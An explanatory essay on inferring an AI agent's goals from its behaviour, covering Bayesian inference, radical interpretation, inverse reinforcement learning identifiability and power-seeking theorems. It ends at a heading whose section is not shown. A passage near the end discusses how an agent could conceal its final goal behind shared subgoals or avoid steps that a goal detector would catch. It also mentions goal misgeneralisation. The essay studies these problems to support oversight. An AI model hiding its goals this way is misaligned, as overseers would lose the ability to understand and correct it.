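# Inferring an AI agent's goals from its behaviour: why it is ambiguous and how knowledge of the environment helps

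## What it means to infer a goal from behaviour

Goal inference is the attempt to work out what an agent is trying to achieve from what it does. An agent is anything that takes in information about its surroundings and acts on them, such as a person, a mouse, a chess program or a robot that carries parcels. Researchers call the surroundings the environment, and usually describe it by its possible states and its dynamics, the probabilities with which each action leads from one state to the next. The agent's policy is the rule that determines what it does in each state, or how likely it is to take each action. The observer is the person or program that watches the agent and tries to infer its goal.

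A goal can be all-or-nothing or graded. An all-or-nothing goal is a goal set, the set of outcomes that the agent counts as success. A graded goal is a reward function, which assigns a number to each state, or to each action in a state, so that one success can be better than another. A goal set can be written as a reward function that assigns 1 to every outcome in the set and 0 to the rest. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) means computing a reward function from observed behaviour.

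Designers train a modern AI system with an automatic procedure that adjusts its policy until its behaviour scores well on tasks they chose, rather than writing a goal into it line by line. They have an intended goal in mind, but a system with a different goal would earn the same scores if that goal led to the same behaviour during training. The designers therefore cannot tell from the scores alone which goal the system has. In new situations, a system with a different goal might competently pursue that goal instead of the intended one, a failure known as goal misgeneralisation.

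### How many goals fit

Suppose a task can end in ten ways, and an observer has seen the agent succeed with three different outcomes. The goal set must contain those three. The observer has no evidence about whether it contains any of the other seven, so 2^7 = 128 goal sets fit the observations.

Before the first observation there were 2^10 = 1,024 candidates, and the three successes removed seven eighths of them. The remaining 128 range from the set containing only the three observed outcomes to the set of all ten, which would describe an agent satisfied by any outcome. Seeing a known success again, even for the hundredth time, removes no candidates. Only a new outcome does, and it halves the number whether it is a success or a failure.

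Any outcome that the observer has not yet seen is in exactly 64 of the 128 sets. An observer who gives all 128 sets equal weight must therefore put the chance that the agent would accept that outcome at one half, the same as before any observation.

Giving equal weight to every goal set that fits the record is often a poor choice. Suppose the agent picks at random each time from the outcomes in its goal set. If the set contains only the three observed outcomes, the chance of seeing them in that order is 1/3 × 1/3 × 1/3, or 1 in 27. If it contains all ten possible outcomes, the chance is 1 in 1,000. The record is therefore about 37 times more probable under the smaller set. This extra information depends on the assumption that the agent picks at random, and the observer needs a rule for using it.

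### Bayes' rule and a delivery robot

Bayes' rule is the standard formula for revising probabilities in the light of evidence. The observer starts with a prior for each candidate goal, the probability it has before any behaviour comes in. For each candidate the observer then works out a likelihood, the probability that an agent with that goal would behave as this one did. Prior times likelihood, rescaled so that the candidates together add up to 1, gives the new probability, called the posterior. In symbols:

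P(goal | behaviour) = P(behaviour | goal) × P(goal) / P(behaviour)

The bar means "given". The denominator is the sum of likelihood times prior over all the candidate goals, and it does the rescaling.

A delivery robot ends every trip in room A, on the east side of a building. An observer considers three possible goals: "reach room A", "reach the charger" and "reach the nearest open east room". The observer gives each a prior probability of 1/3. Because the robot sometimes makes mistakes, it ends a trip in room A with probability 0.9 if its goal calls for room A on that trip, and with probability 0.1 if its goal calls for somewhere else.

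On trip 1, the charger is in room A, and the nearer room, B, is locked. Each of the three goals would lead the robot to A, so all three likelihoods are 0.9 and the probabilities stay at one third each.

On trip 2, room B is open. An agent with the goal "Reach the nearest open east room" should now choose B, so the likelihood of A under that goal drops to 0.1. Multiplying the likelihoods by the priors gives 0.3, 0.3 and 0.033. Dividing by their sum, 0.633, gives 0.47, 0.47 and 0.05.

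On trip 3 room B is still open and the charger has moved to room C. Only "reach room A" still calls for A.

| Trip | Charger | Room B | Robot ends in | "Room A" | "Charger" | "Nearest open east room" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | locked | A | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 2 | A | open | A | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.05 |
| 3 | C | open | A | 0.89 | 0.10 | 0.01 |

The robot ended every trip in room A. An observer who knew only this, and nothing about the building, could not work out which goals called for room A on which trip. The probabilities in the table change only because of the lock and the charger. If the building had stayed as it was on trip 1, a hundred more trips to room A would have left each of the three goals at a probability of one third.

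The result also depends on which goals the observer considers. If A is the only room with a carpet, the observer could add a fourth goal, "reach the carpet", and set all four priors to 1/4. After trip 3, "reach room A" and "reach the carpet" would each have a probability of 0.47, because the trips fit both goals equally well. In the table, which included only three goals, "reach room A" had a probability of 0.89.

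The inference also depends on the robot's competence. If the robot is erratic, and the two probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4 instead of 0.9 and 0.1, the same three trips give only 0.47, 0.32 and 0.21. An observer who overrates the robot's reliability will be far too sure of its goal.

### What the agent believes and what it can do

The likelihoods on trip 3 assumed that the robot knew where the charger was. If nobody has updated its map, a robot that wants the charger and believes it is in A will go to A. If the observer thinks there is a 50% chance that the map is out of date, the likelihood of A under "reach the charger" is halfway between 0.9 and 0.1, which is 0.5, and the posterior for that goal after trip 3 is 0.35 instead of 0.10. The posterior for "reach room A" falls to 0.64. The likelihoods also depend on the robot's abilities. If room B is open but its doorway is too narrow for the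 robot, trip 2 is only weak evidence against "reach the nearest open east room".

An agent's behaviour depends on what it wants, what it believes and what it can do. The philosopher Daniel Dennett built a method of prediction on this. *Intentional Systems* (Dennett, 1971) considers how to predict the moves of a chess computer whose program and wiring are too complicated to follow. The practical way is to ask which move would be most rational given certain goals, constraints (the rules and the position) and information, including misinformation. Dennett called this the intentional stance. It contrasts with the design stance, which predicts from how a thing is meant to function, and the physical stance, which predicts from its physical state and the laws of nature. On his account, whether the computer "really" has beliefs and desires does not affect the prediction, and one can use those words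 for a machine without settling the question.

He also gives a simpler example, in which a mouse can see a cat at one mousehole and cheese at another. Everyone can predict that the mouse will go towards the cheese. The prediction assumes that the mouse wants the cheese, wants to avoid the cat and has a belief about where each of them is, and it would fail without any one of these assumptions.

Dennett saw a weakness in running the method backwards, from the act to the goal. When a prediction about a person fails, he noted, we first suppose that they had not heard, or did not know, or weighted their goals differently, and only much later that they were irrational. This is sensible with people, but it also means that an observer attached to a hypothesis about an agent's goal can nearly always save it by changing the beliefs that go with it. Ascriptions of belief and desire depend on each other,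 in a circle that Dennett called "no accident". For unfamiliar creatures on another planet, he found only a few things outside the circle that could anchor these ascriptions: what the creatures need to survive, the regularities in what they do, and the assumption that natural selection has designed them well for their environment.

A second difficulty, shown in the philosopher Donald Davidson's work on action, is that an agent's act has many effects, and the agent need not have aimed at all of them. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson*, someone flips a switch because they want light and believe that the switch will provide it. Flipping the switch also alerts a prowler outside, whom they know nothing about. An observer who recorded only these two effects would need to know what the person believed to tell which one was the goal.

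### Radical interpretation

In the early 1970s, Donald Davidson and David Lewis asked how far such a circle can be broken. Their problem, radical interpretation, is to find out what someone believes, wants and means by their words, starting with no knowledge of any of the three. Davidson approached it through language. Amoretti, De Caro and Ervas, in *One Hundred Years of Donald Davidson*, describe the circle he faced, in which an interpreter needs to know what the speaker believes to work out what a sentence means, and needs to know what the sentence means to work out what the speaker believes. Davidson held one factor steady while studying the other by assuming that speakers are mostly consistent and mostly right about what is in front of them.

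Choice has the same structure, since it results from belief and desire together. Davidson (1980), in *A Unified Theory of Thought, Meaning, and Action*, uses Richard Jeffrey's version of decision theory, in which an agent ranks statements by how much it would like them to be true. If a statement that is true in any case, such as "it will snow or it will not", has value 0, then the values of snow and no snow, each weighted by its probability, must also add up to 0, so the values determine the probability. An agent that values snow at 3 and no snow at −1 must give snow a probability of 0.25, because 0.25 × 3 + 0.75 × (−1) = 0.

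The observer can't read the agent's beliefs off these preferences, because the observer sees only the ranking, and other numbers produce the same ranking. Values of 1.5 and −1.5 with a probability of 0.5 also put snow above the neutral statement and no snow below it. A richer set of preferences rules out some numbers, but in Jeffrey's theory different values can still account for the same choices if the probabilities change to match. Davidson found this no more troubling than being able to give a weight in grams or in ounces, and for many purposes he may be right. But the descriptions differ in more than units for an observer who wants to know whether an agent took a risk because it cared a great deal about the prize or because it overrated its chances. How the agent acts once it learns the true odds may depend on which explanation is correct.

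In *Radical Interpretation*, Lewis (1974) considers the version of the problem most favourable to the interpreter, who knows every physical fact about a man called Karl, including his whole history and how he would behave in circumstances that never arose. From these facts, the interpreter must work out Karl's beliefs and desires and what his words mean. Lewis wanted to know which constraints connect the physical facts with the mental ones, and was not proposing a procedure for anyone to carry out. He listed six constraints, of which most concern language and two bear directly on goals.

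Lewis's Rationalization Principle requires that the beliefs and desires ascribed to Karl give good reasons for what his body does. In decision theory, this means his act should have the highest expected utility, which is the average value of its possible results, weighted by their probabilities. Far too many combinations of beliefs and desires meet this requirement because, as Davidson pointed out, a change in the assumed values can be offset by a change in the assumed probabilities. So Lewis added a Principle of Charity, under which the interpreter should ascribe to Karl the beliefs and desires that, by the interpreter's own standards, Karl ought to have. In the more careful version, Karl and the interpreter share basic values and a way of learning from evidence, and most differences between them come from their different histories.

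Half of this carries over to machines, since it is often reasonable to assume that a capable system has learned the facts its sensors detect. The other half assumes that the system shares its designers' values, which is what they are trying to find out. In *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"* (1983), Lewis later called his first statement of the problem unduly individualistic, suited to a unique being, and turned to Karl and others of his kind.

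Philosophers disagree about whether two different interpretations could both satisfy every constraint perfectly. The view that there is never one uniquely correct interpretation goes back to W. V. O. Quine, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* traces it through his successors. Lewis granted that compromises between constraints could leave an interpretation partly unsettled, as with the confused desires of a compulsive thief. But he did not accept that there could be two perfect solutions with different beliefs and desires. If anyone proved that the known constraints allowed them, he wrote, this would show only "that we have not yet found all the constraints". He called this a credo, and no proof could count against it. It is still decent working advice, because it gives an observer left with two goals that fit every known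 constraint a reason to look for a further fact about the agent or its surroundings.

Hattiangadi and Stefánsson (2021), in *Radical Interpretation and Decision Theory*, are less hopeful. They argue that existing decision theories either fail to single out the correct interpretation, do not apply to ordinary agents, or need information that the interpreter cannot have. They are disputing the metaphysical claim that the physical facts fully determine what a person believes and wants. An engineer deciding which of three candidate goals a robot has can rely on a much weaker claim, but also has far less information than all the physical facts.

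### When a goal earns its place

So far the observer has assumed that there is a goal to find. This assumption needs an argument, because one can invent a goal for anything. *True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) gives the example of a lectern. If we treat the lectern as a rational agent that believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there, we correctly predict that it will not move. Dennett's answer was that this gives us no predictive power we didn't already have. Everyone already knew the lectern would not move, and the belief and desire were chosen to fit that behaviour.

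The stance works slightly better for a thermostat, but it still leaves many possibilities for what the goal is about. The same control mechanism could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train if someone attached it to different equipment, so nothing inside it is specifically about heat. Dennett then imagined adding an eye that recognises shivering people, some knowledge of geography, and the ability to buy fuel from the cheapest reliable dealer. Each addition reduces the number of other jobs the device could do without internal changes, and the number of interpretations that fit its states. Eventually only one interpretation remains for practical purposes, though he thought that others would always be possible in principle. A system with many links to its environment therefore gives an observer more evidence about its goals than one with few, provided the observer knows what the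 links are.

Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, quantified a similar idea. He had argued in an earlier post that to believe in a powerful intelligence with known preferences is to expect outcomes that rank high in its preference ordering, its list of outcomes from worst to best. To measure how strongly an outcome points to such a process, he took the fraction of possible outcomes that rank at least as high as the one that occurred, and expressed it in bits, where each bit stands for a halving. In the example with ten outcomes, an agent that hits a goal set of three has achieved log2(10/3), or about 1.7 bits. A goal set that contains all ten gives 0 bits, because attributing it to an agent can't be wrong whatever happens and so predicts nothing.

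The measure presupposes the preference ordering, which is what we are trying to infer. Any 30 coin flips produce one of about a billion possible strings, and one could always claim that a mind wanted exactly that string. Yudkowsky's test for such claims was compression. A claim about what a mind wants and how powerful it is should shorten the total description of what happens by more than the claim itself takes to state. Specifying a particular string of 30 flips takes 30 bits, as many as the supposed goal would save, so there is no net saving. He added the condition that no simpler account shortens the description as much. If a coin always lands heads, for example, stating that pattern describes the flips without attributing a desire to the coin.

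In his account, an observer who doesn't know an agent's preferences uses part of the evidence to infer the preference ordering and part to infer how powerful the agent is, then uses both to predict outcomes not yet seen. The predictions must improve by enough to justify the added assumption that the agent has a goal at all. The delivery robot's third trip helps to identify a goal, but there is no later trip on which to test it.

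A reader commenting on Yudkowsky's post pointed out that the measure gives the chance of an outcome at least this good if no optimiser were present, whereas Bayes' rule compares the chance of the actual outcome with and without an optimiser. Suppose any optimiser would achieve at least 100 bits. A result of 10 bits would happen by luck only once in 1,024 cases, yet it would be evidence against an optimiser, which would have done much better. The number of bits therefore cannot replace a likelihood, which requires some view of what the agent could have done.

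*The ground of optimization* (2020) focuses on how a system responds to disturbances rather than on how improbable its results are. It defines an optimizing system as one that tends towards a small set of target configurations from a wide range of starting points, even when it is disturbed along the way. For example, if someone removes walls from a half-built house at night, the builders put them back the next day. A ball in a valley meets the definition weakly, since it rolls to the bottom from anywhere on the slope. A ball accompanied by a robot whose goal is to get it to the bottom also meets the definition, and on an open slope the ball ends up in the same place either way. If a barrier blocks the slope, the ball on its own stays behind it, while a capable robot lifts the ball over.

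## Theorems on which goals produce the same behaviour

The delivery robot sometimes made mistakes, and its map might have been out of date. Suppose instead that the agent is fully competent and has accurate information, and that the observer knows how the environment works and what the agent would do in every state, including states it never visits. Many goals would still fit the agent's behaviour, and theorems describe exactly which ones.

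### The condition a reward must meet

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out which reward functions make a given policy optimal, meaning that no other policy would collect more reward. In the basic version there are finitely many states, and the reward function R is a list with one number for each state. For each action a, a table P_a holds the environment dynamics: the entry in row i and column j is the probability that the action leads from state i to state j. The discount γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count, so that a reward t steps ahead counts for γ^t times its full amount. To keep the formula short, one renames the actions in each state so that the agent's own choice is always a1. The policy is then optimal exactly when

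(P_a1(i) − P_a(i)) (I − γP_a1)^(−1) R ≥ 0

for every state i and every other action a. P_a1(i) stands for row i of the table P_a1, and I for the identity matrix, which has ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere.

The product (I − γP_a1)^(−1) R gives the value of each state, which is the total discounted reward that the agent expects to collect from that state onwards if it follows its policy. Multiplying this by the bracket on the left gives the expected value of the next state after the agent's own choice, minus the expected value of the next state after action a. So the condition requires that no single departure from the policy, in any state, would lead to a next state with a higher expected value. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a set of lecture slides by Oh, derives this from Bellman's optimality principle. The agent receives R(i) in state i whatever it does next, so that term cancels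 and only the values of the next states matter.

If R is zero everywhere, the condition becomes 0 ≥ 0 for any policy, so the all-zero reward fits every agent in every environment. A reward of 5 in every state also fits, because no action then leads to a better state than any other. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, point out that a program searching for a fitting reward may well return a constant one unless its instructions prevent this. A constant reward is the graded counterpart of the goal set that contains all ten outcomes and predicts just as little about behaviour.

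Ng and Russell called the existence of a large set of rewards that fit one policy "degeneracy", and treated it as a key issue for the whole method. One can rule out constant rewards by assuming that the agent sometimes takes each of the actions tied for best. Under a constant reward all actions are tied, so the agent would sometimes take each of them, and an agent that always does the same thing can't have a constant reward. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, call a policy that sometimes takes each of the tied actions "maximally supportive". The assumption can fail, because a program could break every tie in the same way.

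### Two states

Take an environment with two states, A and B, and two actions, stay and switch, which always work. The discount is 0.5. If the agent is in A, it moves to B, and once in B it stays there. Write V for the value of a state under this policy. Then

V(B) = R(B) + 0.5 V(B), so V(B) = 2R(B)

V(A) = R(A) + 0.5 V(B) = R(A) + R(B)

In state A, the agent's action leads to B and the alternative leads back to A, so the condition is V(B) ≥ V(A). That means 2R(B) ≥ R(A) + R(B), which simplifies to R(B) ≥ R(A). In state B, staying leads to B and switching leads to A, which gives the same inequality. The rewards on the two states that fit the policy are therefore exactly those with R(B) ≥ R(A). For example, the agent may receive 1 in B and 0 in A, 1,000 in B and 999 in A, or negative rewards in both states, with the lower one in A. An observer who knows the complete policy can infer only that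 B is at least as good as A.

If an agent always switches states, fewer reward functions can explain its behaviour. Its choice in A requires V(B) ≥ V(A) and its choice in B requires V(A) ≥ V(B), so the two values are equal. This implies that R(A) = R(B), so a preference for one state over the other can't explain the switching. *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Komanduru and Honorio, 2019) separates borderline cases like this, in which no reward makes the observed policy strictly better than its alternatives, from the ordinary case, in which some reward does. In the ordinary case infinitely many rewards fit, even if rewards that differ only in scale are counted as one.

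An agent might shuttle between states because it likes switching, but rewards that depend only on the state can't express that goal. If rewards may also depend on the action, far more reward functions fit the behaviour, and a theorem by Skalse and colleagues in effect shows how to construct them. We can assign each state any value, then choose rewards so that the reward for the agent's action plus the discounted value of the next state equals the current state's value, and the same sum is lower for every other action. For the agent that moves to B and stays, suppose we assign A the value 7 and B the value −3. Switching in A then needs a reward of 8.5, because 8.5 + 0.5 × (−3) = 7, and staying in B needs −1.5. The reward for staying in A can be anything below 3.5, and the reward for switching in B anything below −6.5.

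Ng and Russell responded to the degeneracy by picking one reward with a rule of thumb. As Komanduru and Honorio restate it, the rule favours rewards that make the agent's actions better than the next best ones by the widest margin, subtracts a penalty λ for each unit of reward, positive or negative, and caps the size of each reward. In the two-state case with a cap of 1, the rule maximises 2(R(B) − R(A)) − λ(|R(A)| + |R(B)|). If λ is below 2, the result is R(B) = 1 and R(A) = −1, which describes an agent that likes B and dislikes A. If λ is above 2, both rewards are zero, which describes an agent that cares about nothing. The inferred goal changes with the penalty even though the agent's behaviour is the same. This may not matter to an engineer who wants a machine to copy the behaviour. In the doctoral thesis *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*,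 Skalse (2025) distinguishes imitation, where the inferred reward only has to help the copying, from understanding an agent's motives, where it has to be true.

### Changes to a reward that leave behaviour alone

Some reward functions that fit the behaviour differ only trivially. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number multiplies every policy's total reward by that number, so the policies' ranking doesn't change. If the task never ends, adding a constant k to the reward at every step also preserves the ranking, because it adds k + γk + γ²k + …, or k/(1 − γ), to every total. But if the agent can end the task early, a positive k gives it a reason to keep going.

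Potential shaping is a less obvious change. It starts from a potential, a function Φ that assigns any number to each state (zero to states where the task ends). When the agent takes action a in state s and arrives in state s′, the new reward is

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Consider a path through the states s0, s1, s2 and so on. The added terms, each with its discount, are

(γΦ(s1) − Φ(s0)) + γ(γΦ(s2) − Φ(s1)) + γ²(γΦ(s3) − Φ(s2)) + …

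The γΦ(s1) in the first bracket is cancelled by the second bracket, the γ²Φ(s2) in the second is cancelled by the third, and so on. The discount shrinks the last remaining term towards zero, leaving only −Φ(s0). This depends only on the agent's starting state, so it cannot change which policy is best.

In the two-state case, let the original reward be 1 for each step that begins in B and 0 for each step that begins in A. Set Φ(A) = 0 and Φ(B) = 4.

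| Move | Original reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| A to A | 0 | 0 |
| A to B | 0 | 2 |
| B to B | 1 | −1 |
| B to A | 1 | −3 |

The shaped reward leads to the same behaviour as the original, even though it seems to describe a different agent, one that enjoys arriving in B but dislikes every moment it spends there. Starting in A, moving to B and staying there earns 2 − 0.5 − 0.25 − … = 1 under the shaped reward and 0 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 1 under the original. The agent cannot gain by collecting the arrival bonus repeatedly, because the penalty for going back to A is larger than the next bonus.

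Andrew Ng and two colleagues proved in 1999 that potential shaping preserves optimal behaviour. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, restates the result for agents that choose with some randomness, and writes Φ with the opposite sign. In Kang's proof, shaping adds the same amount Φ(s) to the value of every action in state s, which does not affect the choice between them. Kang also states the converse, that if two rewards lead such an agent to the same choice probabilities in a given environment, they differ only by shaping. Kang credits this to the econometricians Magnac and Thesmar and to later work in machine learning. The converse is false for a perfectly optimal agent, because in the earlier example with the values 7 and −3 the observer could still pick the losing actions' rewards freely.

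### What randomness gives away

The difference between the two kinds of agent comes from the information in their second-best choices. An optimal agent only ever shows the observer its best action. Suppose instead that the agent chooses better actions more often, according to the rule

π(a | s) = exp(βQ(s, a)) / (sum of exp(βQ(s, b)) over all actions b)

Here π(a | s) is the probability that the agent takes action a in state s. Q(s, a) is the total discounted reward the agent can expect if it takes a in s and acts optimally afterwards, and β sets how strongly these values influence its choices. Researchers call this model of choice Boltzmann rationality. For any two actions in the same state, the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities equals β times the difference in their Q values, so an observer who knows β can calculate that difference from the probabilities.

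In state A of the two-state case, switching is worth more than staying by half of R(B) − R(A). Suppose β is 1. If the agent switches 73% of the time, the logarithm of 0.73/0.27 is about 1, so R(B) is about 2 higher than R(A). If it switches 95% of the time, the difference is about 5.9. An optimal agent would switch every time in both cases. The all-zero reward no longer fits every behaviour, since it would make the agent stay and switch equally often. If rewards depend only on the state, the behaviour in this example determines them up to an added constant.

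Kang's theorem covers a closely related rule in which the agent takes its own future randomness into account. Skalse and colleagues prove that both rules leave the same ambiguity. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) extends results on what such agents reveal to continuous states and actions. In its model, the agent earns a bonus for unpredictable choices, and each reward function has exactly one optimal policy, so the agent never has to choose arbitrarily between equally good policies.

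For environments in general, Skalse proves that a Boltzmann-rational policy determines the ranking of all possible policies, and that an optimal policy usually does not. The proof for the optimal agent is a counting argument. With two states and two actions, there are only nine patterns of best actions (in each state, one action, the other, or a tie), but a continuum of reward functions that rank policies differently. For example, an optimal agent that values three rooms at 10, 9 and 0 will always choose the first, and so will one that values them at 10, 0 and 9. Only an agent that sometimes errs, as a Boltzmann-rational one does, shows which room it would choose if the first were locked.

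It is doubtful how much of this holds in practice. The observer has to know β, the agent's degree of rationality, because doubling the rewards and halving β leaves the agent's choices unchanged, but β is rarely known in advance. The randomness must also have the assumed form. Skalse and colleagues warn, in the related case of people comparing two stretches of behaviour, that Boltzmann noise carries information about the size of differences that many other kinds of noise lack. Very capable agents also make few mistakes for the observer to learn from. If β is 10 and one action is worth 2 more than another, the agent takes the worse one about once in 485 million choices. With the unlimited data the theorems assume, the observer would still learn the difference, but in a realistic length of time they can learn little more than they would from watching an optimal agent.

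The randomness also has more than one possible explanation. Economists usually model it as momentary influences on each option that the observer can't see, while machine learning researchers usually model it with the bonus for unpredictability. Kang proves that the two models produce identical behaviour when their scales match, so no one could tell from a record of states and actions whether an agent has passing whims or prefers to vary its choices.

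Kim and colleagues set an upper limit on how much each imperfect agent loses compared with the best policy, without assuming any particular form of randomness. They keep every reward that is consistent with all the limits. Suppose a second agent with the same reward starts in A and stays there, and the observer knows that it loses at most 0.5. In the two-state case its loss is R(B) − R(A), so that difference lies between 0 and 0.5. The optimal agent's behaviour could not provide this upper limit, and the second agent's does so only because the observer already knew a limit on its loss.

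### Harmless and harmful ambiguity

A reward function is only partially identifiable if even unlimited data would not single it out. Skalse and colleagues argue that whether this matters depends on what the observer wants to use the reward function for. Reward functions that the observer cannot tell apart from the data form a group, and the ambiguity is harmless for a given question if the answer is the same for every member of the group. For example, it is harmless when the observer wants to predict what an optimal agent will do next in the same environment, because the same actions are optimal there under every reward function in the group.

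Some ambiguity is harmless whatever the environment's dynamics. An optimal agent behaves the same if we multiply its rewards by ten, or if we shape them with a potential that depends only on the state and leave the discount unchanged. Choosing among these candidate rewards is like Davidson's choice between grams and ounces. Other candidates produce the same behaviour only where the observer watched, and different behaviour in a new environment. This ambiguity is harmful, and shaping can quite easily lead to it.

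One way is through the discount. If the agent in the table becomes more patient, with a discount of 0.9 instead of 0.5, it still goes to B under the original reward. Under the shaped reward, going to B and staying there earns 2 − 9 = −7, while staying in A earns 0, so the agent stays in A. The shaping terms cancelled before only because the discount in the formula matched the agent's. Skalse proves that if the data cannot distinguish a reward from its shaped versions, they cannot guarantee a correct reward for a different discount, except in environments where the agent's actions don't affect what happens.

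A second way depends on whether moves or actions earn the reward. Suppose the shaped numbers are attached to actions instead of moves, so that the agent gets 2 for switching in A, 0 for staying in A, −1 for staying in B and −3 for switching in B. As long as both actions work, nobody can tell the difference, because each action always produces the same move. Suppose the switch in A is then disconnected, so that using it leaves the agent in A. An agent rewarded for moves has no reason to leave B, but one rewarded for actions takes the −3 to return to A and then uses the disconnected switch forever. Under its reward, this is worth −3 + 0.5 × 4 = −1, compared with −2 for staying in B. Kang's version of shaping has this form, since it includes the average potential of the next state, under the old dynamics, in the reward for the action.

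Economists often resolve the ambiguity from reward shaping by fixing the reward of one action in each state. Kang proves that the choice probabilities, the dynamics and the discount then determine all the other rewards. In a well-known study of when to replace bus engines, the fixed reward is that of replacing the engine, and the replacement cost is part of the model. A known cost is useful background knowledge, but a number chosen by convention only selects one of the reward functions that explain the same behaviour, and the others may lead to different behaviour once the dynamics change.

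Chance adds to the ambiguity because different rewards can have the same average. Suppose an action turns on a red or a blue light with equal probability, and doing nothing gives a reward of 0. An agent that receives 1 for either colour and an agent that receives 10 for red and −8 for blue will both act, since the average reward is 1 for each. If somebody changes the mechanism so that red comes up only 10% of the time, the average is still 1 for the first agent but falls to −6.2 for the second, which now does nothing.

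Skalse and colleagues prove a general version of this. They consider a new environment whose transition probabilities differ, however slightly, from the old ones for some states and actions. For any true reward, and any choice of average rewards for those actions in the new environment, there is a reward that has those averages and fits the old behaviour perfectly. Skalse later measured the distance between rewards on a scale where 0 means that two rewards rank all policies alike and 1 is the largest possible distance. He showed that the distance between two rewards that fit the same data can be arbitrarily close to 1, even if the dynamics differ for only one action in one state.

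But the theorem is about the worst case. If the chance of red rises from 50% to 51%, a reward that averaged 1 before and averages −1 now must give about −99 for red and 101 for blue. An observer who has reason to think such rewards improbable can set most of them aside. The theorem also requires rewards that depend on the state the action leads to, not just on the action. It shows that behaviour in one environment cannot by itself guarantee anything about another, but assumptions about the agent, or observations in several environments, might still make such inferences possible.

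An observer who sees only the path an agent took, and not its whole policy, can infer even less about its goals. According to Skalse and colleagues, if the agent is optimal, the rewards in states it didn't visit could have any values that don't make entering those states better than staying on the path.

### Final goals that share their first steps

So far the candidates have been different reward functions for one complete policy. A different kind of ambiguity arises when the agent has not finished, because many final goals call for the same preparation. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen's essay *Ultimate ends may be easily hidable behind convergent subgoals* (2022) gives the example of a farmer who turns the earth, sows seed, pulls up weeds, sprays for pests and puts up a fence. Each step makes it more certain that the farmer is trying to grow crops, but none helps to show whether the farmer will eat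 the crops or sell them, because the steps fit both final goals equally well, as the delivery robot's first trip did.

Benson-Tilsen adds that an observer is more likely than one might expect to see these uninformative steps. Suppose there are a hundred possible final goals, and each requires money plus one special step that no other goal requires. Only one of the 101 kinds of step is shared, but every agent takes it, so earning money is half of what any agent does. In the same way, when buses arrive at random times, most passengers ride crowded buses even though most buses are not crowded.

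Benson-Tilsen suspects, but doesn't know, that an agent could get quite far towards an unusual goal by taking only steps that many other agents would take. An engineer designing a machine, for example, does much of the work that its eventual use requires before anybody can see what that use is. If the suspicion is right, the steps that distinguish one final goal from another may be few and come late. An agent might also come to avoid those steps, either because it is hiding its goal or because its designers trained it against a detector of bad goals. A commenter on the essay points out that an obedient system would look much the same, since it too would acquire the ability to act and then wait for its overseer to say how to use it.

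Theorems about which goals produce the same behaviour are usually called power-seeking theorems. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares published one model in 2015, and Alexander Turner and colleagues published another in 2021. A small example shows the idea behind Turner's. A corridor forks, with one exit on the left and three on the right, all equally far away, and the agent's reward gives each exit a different number. There are 24 ways to assign four different numbers to four exits. In 18 of them the highest number is on the right, so an optimal agent goes right. An observer who sees the agent go right can therefore rule out only 6 of the 24 rewards. If the agent had gone left, the observer could have ruled out 18 and would know its favourite exit. An optimal agent keeps more options open under most of the candidate rewards, so seeing it do so is weak evidence for any one of them.

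In *What power seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad sets out five challenges for theorems of this kind and disputes how much they tell us about existential risk from AI. Their use here requires only that the goals an observer takes seriously share a step, which is a much weaker claim than a forecast of danger. Even so, counting reward functions doesn't show how probable each one is. If training makes one of the 24 rewards far more likely than the others, the observer should treat it as far more likely from the start, and seeing the agent turn right will hardly change that.

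Mistaking a shared step for the goal itself can lead to bad outcomes. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) give a simple example where a reward function confuses means and ends only slightly, yet a system that optimises it does very badly by the true reward. An observer of the farmer could make the same error by inferring a reward for growing crops. That reward would fit every day of work in the field, but a machine built to maximise it would keep planting even when there was nobody left to eat or buy the crops.

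## Theorems on what known environments and priors add

An agent's choice is evidence about its goal only in relation to the options it passed over. The theorems so far assumed that the observer watched a single environment and had no view on which rewards were likely, but observers often know more than that or can arrange to learn more.

### The options that were open

If the agent picks at random from its goal set, the three different successes in the earlier task with ten possible outcomes have a likelihood of 1/27 when the set contains only those three outcomes and 1/1,000 when it contains all ten. Joshua Tenenbaum and Thomas Griffiths, who study how people generalise from a few examples, call this advantage of smaller sets the size principle.

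The advantage grows with each observation, because every further success divides a set's likelihood by its size. If all 128 candidate sets start out equally probable, the three successes leave a 36% chance that the agent would accept any particular unseen outcome, instead of 50%. After twelve successes, all among the same three outcomes, the chance is 4%. Repeated successes are now evidence for a smaller goal set, because an agent with a larger one would probably have reached a different outcome by then. They added no information when the observer could only rule out sets that didn't fit.

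Suppose, though, that the other seven outcomes were behind locked doors. An agent that would accept all ten can pick only from the three it can reach, so its likelihood is also 1/27. All 128 sets then have the same likelihood, and the chance that the agent would accept any given unseen outcome returns to 50%, however many successes are observed. If two of the seven doors were open, the chance after three successes would be 31% for each outcome behind an open door and still 50% for each of the other five. An observer who didn't know about the doors would put the chance at 36% for each of the seven.

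The calculation also depends on the agent choosing at random among the outcomes it accepts. An agent that accepts all ten outcomes but always goes to one of the three nearest would leave the same record as an agent that accepts only those three. An observer using the size principle would then become more and more confident in the wrong conclusion.

### Measuring a reward with lotteries

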